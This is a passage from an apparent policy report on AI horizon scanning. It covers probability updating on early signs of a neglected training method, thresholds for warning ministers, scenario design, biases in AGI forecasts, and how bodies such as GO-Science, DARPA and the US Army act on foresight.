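The absence of a sign is also evidence. Suppose the deadline passes and nobody has trained a 50-layer network. The chance of seeing no sign is 20 per cent if the method is viable and 80 per cent if it is not, a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so the probability that the method is viable falls from 5 to 1.3 per cent. Analysts tend to skip this update because nothing has happened to prompt it, so lists of promising methods grow longer every year. Putting the deadline in a calendar gives analysts a reminder to update.

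### When to warn

The analyst now has a probability but still has to decide what to do about it. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the method is viable. A warning is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the minister would respond to a warning by having new export controls drafted. If the method then fails, the ministry loses £5 million in staff time and goodwill. If the method succeeds and nobody has drafted anything, the delay costs £20 million. The threshold for issuing a warning is therefore a 5 / (5 + 20), or 20 per cent, chance that the method will succeed.

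The £40 million overhaul of the chip restrictions needs stronger evidence than a warning does, because it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40 per cent. The analyst should keep watching after the first sign, when the probability is 17 per cent, and warn the minister after the second, when it is 24 per cent. The mistaken figure of 46 per cent would have led the ministry to overhaul the restrictions as well.

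Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary because they would rather spend slightly too much on watching false positives than miss a major change. A low threshold is sensible for a list that only analysts read, but warnings to ministers need a higher one because *F* is larger.

Thresholds also depend on lead time. If the rival system is only six months away, early drafting might save £5 million instead of £20 million, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Ministers should know in advance that about four in five of the warnings that only just reach a 20 per cent threshold will be false alarms. If they learn this only after several false alarms, they may ignore the next warning.

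### When scenarios serve better than probabilities

The same two signs lead to different actions if the starting probability changes. They raise a starting probability of 3 per cent to 16 per cent, which is too low for a warning, but raise one of 10 per cent to 40 per cent, the threshold for an overhaul. Nobody can be certain whether 3, 5 or 10 per cent was correct, because neglected fields differ in ways that might matter.

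Probabilities work best when there are many similar past cases and a clear definition of the event. When specialists give estimates ranging from 1 to 30 per cent and cannot explain why they differ, a scenario is often more useful. With a scenario, the ministry can ask which of its policies would fail if the method succeeded, without first agreeing on how likely that is.

Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for agreement on the odds. The review also points out that a bare forecast is hard to act on, because an official who is told that an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether any particular decision would change that chance.

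But a ministry that uses scenarios still needs probabilities. It can imagine far more futures than it can plan for, and it leaves most of them out because they seem too unlikely. It also needs at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend. The easiest steps to justify are those that would help in nearly every scenario. FAS (2026), an American science policy group, reports that participants at a January 2026 meeting on AGI called these "no-regrets" actions. One might be requiring developers to report what their systems can do, as well as how much computation they used.

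### Scenarios that vary speed and scenarios that vary the route

Governments have begun to publish scenarios for AI, and most distinguish them by the speed of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five. Those five also differ in areas such as jobs and international cooperation, but their main technical difference is whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated.

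The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a method that allowed much more variation. Its team listed 25 factors that might affect important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each of the nine is either true or false in a given future, which makes 512 combinations. One factor is whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses it that way. Another is whether 20 or more countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. The centre's *The future of AI* presents five final scenarios, from a new AI winter (a long slump in research) to an intelligence explosion.

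This method's strength is that anyone can inspect its assumptions. None of the nine factors covers which technical approach is used to build AI, and some definitions assume the current approach. For example, the factor for powerful models that anyone can download counts only those trained with more than 10^27 operations. If somebody used the ministry's method to build an equally capable model with a hundredth of that computation, the factor would still be false.

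The discarding rules matter even more. A rule against one pair of values removes a quarter of the table, or 128 combinations. One such rule excludes every future in which the United States and China escalate their rivalry over AI before AI can speed up research that much. The team reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without very rapid gains. A race to build cheap humanoid robots might prove that wrong, but the rule removes that possibility before anyone can consider it. The team acknowledges that judgements of plausibility vary, and it asked outside experts to look for blind spots.

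The simple remedy is to add a tenth factor, such as whether the best systems need enormous data centres. This would double the number of combinations to 1,024, and half of them would challenge the assumption behind the ministry's chip restrictions. The table below shows how two scenarios that vary speed and two that vary the route would test three policies.

| Scenario | Chip restrictions | Finding projects by electricity use | Safety test before release |
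|---|---|---|---|
| Language models improve slowly | Work | Works | Works |
| Language models improve quickly | Work, with less time to adjust them | Works | Works if testers keep up |
| Cheap training succeeds | Fail | Fails | Covers only developers who come forward |
| Models keep learning after release | Work | Works | Out of date within weeks |

The first two rows help a ministry decide how many testers to hire and how soon. They don't show whether a policy might fail altogether, which is the usual subject of warnings about neglected fields.

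### Whether existing forecasts assume a single route

Sarma and colleagues review the main methods for predicting when AGI will arrive. They define AGI mainly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the review's prose from the researchers' outlines, and the researchers corrected false citations and other errors. They saw no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction, but language models tend to repeat the dominant view, so the review is unlikely to identify overlooked routes to AGI.

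In surveys, experts estimate when a milestone will arrive. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116. These surveys do not assume a particular route to the milestone, but the medians do not show which routes the experts expect. A median of 2047 could combine one group that expects language models to get there in the 2030s with another that expects a new approach to do so in the 2060s.

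Forecasting websites have the same gap. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than the ones many researchers use.

*Compute models* estimate when developers will have enough computation to match some benchmark, typically the human brain. Ajeya Cotra published the best-known one in 2020, with a median estimate of about 2050. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and the review notes that the step from equal computation to equal intelligence is an assumption. These models can include gradual gains in efficiency, but a sudden hundredfold gain from a new training method would make their forecasts far too late.

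*Trend extrapolation* extends measurements such as METR's time horizons, which come almost entirely from language models. It therefore relies most directly on the assumption that AI will keep advancing through language models, and it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues recognise the problem. They call the question of whether scaling up current methods is enough arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. People who think it is enough expect AGI by the early 2030s, while those who think AI needs new ideas give dates from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or later. But according to the review, even the second group expects AGI to come from deep learning, so the typology has little room for a route without neural networks. Sarma and colleagues also largely assume that current investment and scaling will continue, and they do not develop the alternative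 in detail.

Their suggested triggers for rethinking a plan have the same slant. One is AI that completes several-week software projects by itself, and another is AI that does more than half of AI research. Both are concrete and worth watching, but neither would reveal that a different approach had started to catch up unless that approach was good at programming.

The methods behind the move towards earlier dates are less independent than the review claims when it argues that their agreement makes the signal stronger. Survey respondents, website forecasters and modellers all watched the same language models improve, and many read one another's work. The review also cites an "independent" European assessment, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. RAND's European arm published that assessment,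 several of its authors work at the same RAND centre that produced the review, and it draws partly on the same surveys and models. Counting it as separate confirmation repeats the mistake that turned 24 per cent into 46 per cent.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that every group has shortened its estimates, but it concludes that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

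A ministry could learn more from the same forecasters by asking conditional questions, as the RAND review recommends for policy choices. It might ask for the probability of AGI by 2040 if language models stop improving in 2028, and for the most likely route to it in that case. The answers would show whether a forecaster has considered routes other than language models.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

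Long-range technology forecasts have a better record than their reputation suggests. For *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory asked experts to judge how far predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 had come true. Overall accuracy was quite high, and forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons.

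This is encouraging for a ministry that wants to look 20 years ahead, but it is little evidence about neglected fields. Kott and Perconti could score only the predictions that somebody had written down. A technology that no one mentioned in the 1990s could not lower the score, however much it mattered by 2020. Armies also pay for much of the technology they forecast, so their predictions partly describe their own plans, and nobody has comparable plans for an unfunded field. Predictions about physical technology were less accurate, which is a reason to give wide ranges for when useful household robots will arrive.

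Short-range AI forecasts have recently erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) to predict AI results on several tests. The experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Both figures are well below the ministry's 20 per cent threshold for a warning. On three other tests, the experts assigned probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent to the results that followed, and the superforecasters assigned 7 to 20 per cent.

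These errors concerned the most closely watched part of AI. Specialists in a neglected field have fewer past results to go on, so their dates deserve even less confidence. But that doesn't justify moving every date earlier. The same participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, and Sarma and colleagues report an older tendency, based on limited data, to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years regardless of when the prediction was made. If language models keep improving faster than experts expect, rival approaches from neglected fields will also have less time to reach an important capability first.

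A ministry will struggle to check its own probabilities for neglected routes. Suppose it gives each of 40 routes a 5 per cent chance of success. If that estimate is right, there is still a 13 per cent chance that none succeeds, rising to 45 per cent if the true figure is 2 per cent. It could take decades to tell which figure is correct.

Indicators give an answer much sooner. With a 5 per cent chance that the training method is viable, the chance of the 50-layer result within two years is

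0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23 per cent

If the analyst makes 60 separate forecasts like that one for different routes, about 14 of the indicators should appear. If 25 do, the analyst has underestimated how fast small fields move and can correct the remaining estimates while there is still time to use them.

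## How governments organise the work and act on warnings

A warning is useful only if it reaches an official with the money and authority to respond. The bodies governments use to look for new technologies differ greatly in how close they are to such officials.

### Who scans and who must respond

| Body | Who scans | How often | How far ahead | How it ranks items | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
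| GO-Science, Britain's Government Office for Science | Civil servants, with outside experts | Continuously; AI scenarios in 2023 and 2026 | To 2030, with notes on 2040 | Gives its scenarios no probabilities | Nobody; departments choose |
| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore | A small team in the Prime Minister's Office | Continuously; national scenarios every few years | About 20 years | Officials' judgement | Nobody formally, but senior officials discuss the results |
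| GESDA, Geneva | Researchers in each field | Yearly | 5, 10 and 25 years | Scores for the significance of an advance and the scope for useful action | Nobody |
| NATO Science and Technology Organization | Scientists and analysts from member countries | Trends reports in 2020, 2023 and 2025 | 20 years | Likely military effect and readiness | Nobody; each member decides |
| DARPA, United States | Programme managers, who usually stay three to five years | Continuously | Programmes last a few years but aim further ahead | Set questions about each proposal | DARPA itself, by funding research |

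DARPA is the only one of the five that can act on its own findings. The United States created it (as ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it tries to prevent surprise by funding the surprising research itself. Its managers have to answer questions that a former director, George Heilmeier, drew up in the 1970s, including who would care if the project succeeded and what test would show halfway through whether it was working. A ministry could usefully ask the same questions, but they apply only to ideas that somebody has already proposed.

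Singapore's centre relies on its contacts in government. It trains civil servants, and senior officials from across the ministries meet to discuss its work, so a warning can reach policymakers without a published report. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check unpublished work.

The Government Office for Science's *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) describes a list of more than 350 technologies in eight families. The office's staff built the list with over 150 experts so that departments would use the same words for the same things, and they add new technologies as their scanning finds them. They acknowledge that a new technology often combines several older ones and may belong in two families. The office also offers civil servants training, advice and a scanning service (*Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*).

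When an area looks important, GO-Science writes a rapid assessment for departments. In *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), an article on the website of the trade association techUK, GO-Science staff count the release of ChatGPT as a technology surprise. They later consulted more than 40 experts to find out how much of the excitement about AI in robotics was hype. That is a sensible response to a surprise, but it doesn't show that the office can anticipate one. Publication can also be slow. GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, after reasoning models and DeepSeek's R1 had appeared.

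No common standard exists for organising horizon scanning or acting on its warnings. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, reports that practices vary widely and calls for robust standards. Even a very broad exercise, such as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026*, which drew on 192 scientists and technologists, leaves the response to others.

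### What they say about other approaches to AI

GO-Science's 2026 scenarios include approaches other than today's language models. In "Slow Burn", the least disruptive scenario, progress slows after 2028, partly because current architectures reach their limits. GO-Science warns that developers might then find a new architecture in the 2030s and catch institutions off guard. An annex discusses continual learning, robots and brain-inspired chips. But in the faster scenarios, progress comes mainly from scaling up existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and AI that does AI research. None of the five scenarios describes a different approach overtaking language models before 2030.

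The warning can also get lost when a department adapts the scenarios. Britain's health department assumed high AI capability and used only the three faster scenarios. This was reasonable because its main question was how the health service should use advanced AI, but it also removed "Slow Burn" and its warning about new architectures. The department also worried about depending on a few suppliers, a problem that would change completely if a method let hospitals run strong models on their own computers.

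GESDA expects significant advances in world models and robots to take close to ten years and calls them highly uncertain. Its separate entry, *Alternative AI*, suggests that the gains from scaling could peter out within ten years, renewing interest in other methods, or that bigger models could acquire the missing abilities by themselves. This entry addresses the question more directly than anything else from the five bodies, but "alternative AI" is not among the four areas on the radar's main AI page.

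NATO's 2025 report lists a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology among six large trends. This trend concerns competition between countries, so analysts cannot use it to track one technical approach against another. Singapore's centre works mostly on broad social and political change. DARPA has put the most money into alternative approaches to AI. It funded a brain-inspired chip that IBM unveiled in 2014, and started programmes on continual learning in 2017 and neurosymbolic systems in 2022.

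National security researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute argue that breakthroughs are unlikely to come from scale alone and that government should prepare for hybrid systems and specialised models, as reported in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026). It is reasonable to expect hybrids, because most of the approaches that have made progress already include a language model.

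### Foresight that did not reach the US Army's scientists

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, studied how the US Army tries to avoid being surprised by technology. The study's chapter on foresight, *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), describes three programmes.

Focused Excursions are quarterly events on what might be possible in 2040 and beyond. The Futures Studies Program develops the Army's ideas about how it will operate in 2040, usually at the "secret" level. Neither admits people from companies or universities. Senior commanders generally supply the questions, so scientists have little chance to raise a development that no commander has asked about. The wider scientific workforce could not easily get the results of either programme.

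The third programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, works publicly through a blog, a podcast and videos, and brings in outsiders. The Army set it up after the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a failure of imagination. However, it has very few staff and no process for turning its ideas into research projects. The committee found "no substantive evidence of integration" between the Army's foresight and its science.

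The Army Research Laboratory does about 90 per cent of the Army's early-stage research. According to the National Academies' *The Army's Essential Research Programs* (2026), a board of five people is mainly responsible for horizon scanning there, and the Mad Scientist Initiative has no visible influence on the laboratory's work.

The committee recommended a shared system for recording ideas and tracking what happens to them, so that leaders see the ideas early in the budget process. It also wanted a stronger role for the Army's 40 or more senior research scientists. The advice is plausible, but the committee relied largely on presentations by officials and experts, and the foresight chapter does not identify a surprise that better links would have prevented.

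The committee was more reassuring about the research itself, judging the Army's main programmes sufficient for the futures that people can already foresee. It based this judgement on comparing the programmes with fictional scenarios it had written, a method that cannot reveal a gap no committee member imagined.

The imaginary ministry could easily repeat the Army's mistake. If it classifies its report on the cheaper training method because the report discusses weaknesses in the chip restrictions, the neuroscientists who could check the method will never read it. It could instead classify only the policy discussion and send the technical part to every laboratory that works on training methods.

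### Responding without certainty

After the first good sign, the ministry's analyst estimated a 17 per cent chance that the training method is viable, just below the threshold for warning the minister. Several responses are cheap enough to consider at that stage. The costs below are illustrative.

A ministry could fund a small research programme in a neglected field. Four researchers would cost £600,000 a year, at £150,000 each including computing. The ministry would then have people who could judge a new result within days and who knew everyone in the field. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research did something similar for neural networks from 2004, when few other funders were interested.

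Small programmes often drift towards safer work. The National Academies' committee saw a continuing risk that pressure for quick results would turn the Army's early research into engineering. Small programmes can also be hard to close, because researchers nearly always want another year. The ministry could fund three years and renew the programme only if the method had worked in a network of 50 layers. A further problem is that a large funder's choices affect which fields survive, as ARPA's did for neural networks in the 1960s.

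The committee proposed a flowchart for deciding whether to invest in a technology, adopt it or only monitor it. Under one of its rules, the Army has little need to pay for research that is likely to succeed commercially. The rule makes sense where companies are already spending, and the committee believed that private investment in some of the Army's research areas was orders of magnitude higher than the Army's own. But the rule could give the wrong answer for a neglected field. A cheaper way to train AI has obvious commercial value, yet perhaps no company is funding the research, so an official should ask who is funding it now. Applying the flowchart also depends on judgement. In one of the committee's examples, a table records no civilian market for a technology, but the text beneath it describes a large one.

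**Commission a replication.** The ministry could pay an independent laboratory £300,000 to repeat the method at ten times the scale. Suppose the trial has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the method is viable and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. The ministry will draft new export controls only if the trial succeeds. As before, early drafting saves £20 million if the method is viable and wastes £5 million if it is not. The trial is then worth

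0.17 × 0.80 × £20 million − 0.83 × 0.10 × £5 million = £2.3 million

which is far more than it costs. But if the trial takes so long that drafting afterwards would save only £5 million, its value falls to about £265,000 and the ministry should not bother.

A replication can also fail because the new team lacks a practical skill that the inventors never wrote down. Langan Riekhof and Lin caution that many early claims of a revolutionary breakthrough are hype and do not survive independent testing. As a counterexample, they describe the 1982 discovery of prions (infectious proteins), which contradicted the accepted view that anything infectious needed DNA or RNA and eventually changed the rules on food and blood safety. The ministry should therefore let the inventors inspect a failed trial before it drops the method.

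A ministry could appoint a devil's advocate, an official who spends half their time arguing that its main assumptions are wrong. This would cost about £50,000 a year. Langan Riekhof and Lin want decision-makers to have a permanent post of this kind, like the contrarian units in American and Israeli intelligence. They hope it would at least produce contingency plans for events that seem unlikely.

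When a devil's advocate fails, it is usually because colleagues know the advocate is paid to disagree and stop listening. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas in a group than people told to disagree. Israel's military intelligence set up its devil's advocate unit after the surprise of 1973, but Hamas still surprised the country in 2023. The ministry might do better to find a specialist who believes in the training method and guarantee that person two meetings a year with the minister.

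**Governments should rehearse their response to a surprise.** For example, twenty officials could spend two days practising how they would respond to news that a rival has trained a leading model without a large data centre. At £500 a day each, this would cost £20,000. They might discover that nobody has the authority to suspend an export licence over a weekend, or that the ministry has no agreed way to explain the news to the public. *Preventing Technology Surprise* (National Academies, 2026) recommends rehearsals because they reveal gaps in plans and make leaders and scientists more adaptable, which should help even if the real surprise is different.

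The people playing the rival may do what they would do themselves. Langan Riekhof and Lin say this happens when players lack detailed knowledge of the other side's thinking and culture. Experts also told the committee that traditional wargames work only for near-term technologies, because later ones are too uncertain. A rehearsal is useful only if someone fixes the gaps it reveals, so each gap needs a named official and a deadline.

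**Governments can write rules that do not assume one architecture.** Langan Riekhof and Lin advise governments to develop rules before a technology matures and to allow for several technical paths. The European Union's AI Act already does this in part. Besides setting a computation threshold, it lets the European Commission designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including the model's abilities and number of users.

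Rules based on what a model can do are expensive to apply. If a test costs £100,000, testing the five developers with the largest data centres costs £500,000, while testing 50 developers of all sizes costs £5 million. Such rules also take effect later than a computation threshold, because a developer knows before training how much computation it will use but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Test results may also depend on the test conditions, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, which received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The ministry could keep the computation threshold as a cheap first filter and also require any developer to report a model that passes a short list of tests.

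These five responses serve different purposes, so the ministry can choose more than one. At 17 per cent, the replication and the rehearsal are easy to justify because together they cost £320,000 and would be useful within a year. The research programme makes more sense for a route that might take 20 years.

### Preparing, and answering for not preparing

Langan Riekhof and Lin quote the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does". Their advice on resilience also includes assembling a team of trusted experts before a surprise and deciding in advance who will speak to the public. They give the example of quantum computers, which most specialists expect to break today's encryption eventually. Agencies could plan now for the exposure of their old secrets without knowing when it will happen. Langan Riekhof and Lin don't cost or rank their recommendations, so a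 ministry with a small budget would have to do both itself.

Their most unusual recommendation is that reviews after a surprise should examine why officials did not act on the warnings they had, why nobody wrote a contingency plan and what losses the inaction caused. Inquiries usually focus on why analysts failed to give warning, and Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that this lets policymakers avoid responsibility for their own inaction.

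Reviewing past warnings would punish good decisions if the review covered only the warnings that came true. Suppose a minister receives 20 warnings, each with a 10 per cent chance of proving right, and correctly decides that none is worth a response. About two will still prove right. A review of only those two would find that the minister ignored a correct warning both times, which would push the next minister to respond to every warning.

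Under a fairer system, the minister would state in writing, within 30 days of a warning, whether the ministry will act, why, and what evidence would change the decision. Reviewers would then judge all 20 decisions on what the minister knew at the time, but a minister who had never replied could not use that defence.

### Races, hype and the incentive to exaggerate

Critics object that warnings of technological surprise can do harm. The standard example is the "missile gap". In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was about to gain a dangerous lead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

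SIGNAL Magazine, an American defence publication, places recent reports about lost technological leads in the same tradition. Experts told the magazine that the advantage in war goes to the side that makes the best use of its existing technology, rather than the side that is ahead in the laboratory. GO-Science's AI scenarios include a similar danger. In the most extreme one, competition between the United States and China leads developers to neglect safety.

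Organisations that issue warnings can also gain from overstating them. An agency that funds research can expect a larger budget if politicians fear a foreign breakthrough. Think tanks that study surprise, including the Hoover Institution's own Tech Futures Lab, benefit when governments worry about it. Suppose the true chance that a method is viable is 10 per cent, but an agency reports 30 per cent. On the ministry's figures, drafting controls has an expected loss of £2.5 million at the true chance, but the inflated estimate makes it look like an expected gain of £2.5 million.

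But ignoring warnings would not remove the bias, because other people gain from complacency. A company that has spent billions on language models has an interest in telling ministers that no other approach to AI matters.

A government can reduce the problem by ensuring that the team estimating the probability receives none of the money that a high estimate would release. GO-Science is closer to this arrangement than DARPA, because it assesses technologies for departments that make their own decisions. The drawback is that the people who know a neglected field best usually work in it and want it funded. The ministry can still take evidence from them, as long as somebody with no stake in the field sets the final estimate and the ministry later checks the estimates against what happened.

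The wording of a warning also affects whether it starts a race. The Gaither Committee compared American and Soviet strength, and the natural response to such a comparison is to build more. The ministry's analyst could report the four papers as a sign that a rival may soon overtake the country, or as a sign that a certain kind of project would go undetected under the chip restrictions. The second version is more accurate, since nobody yet knows which country would benefit. The minister can also respond to it by changing a rule.
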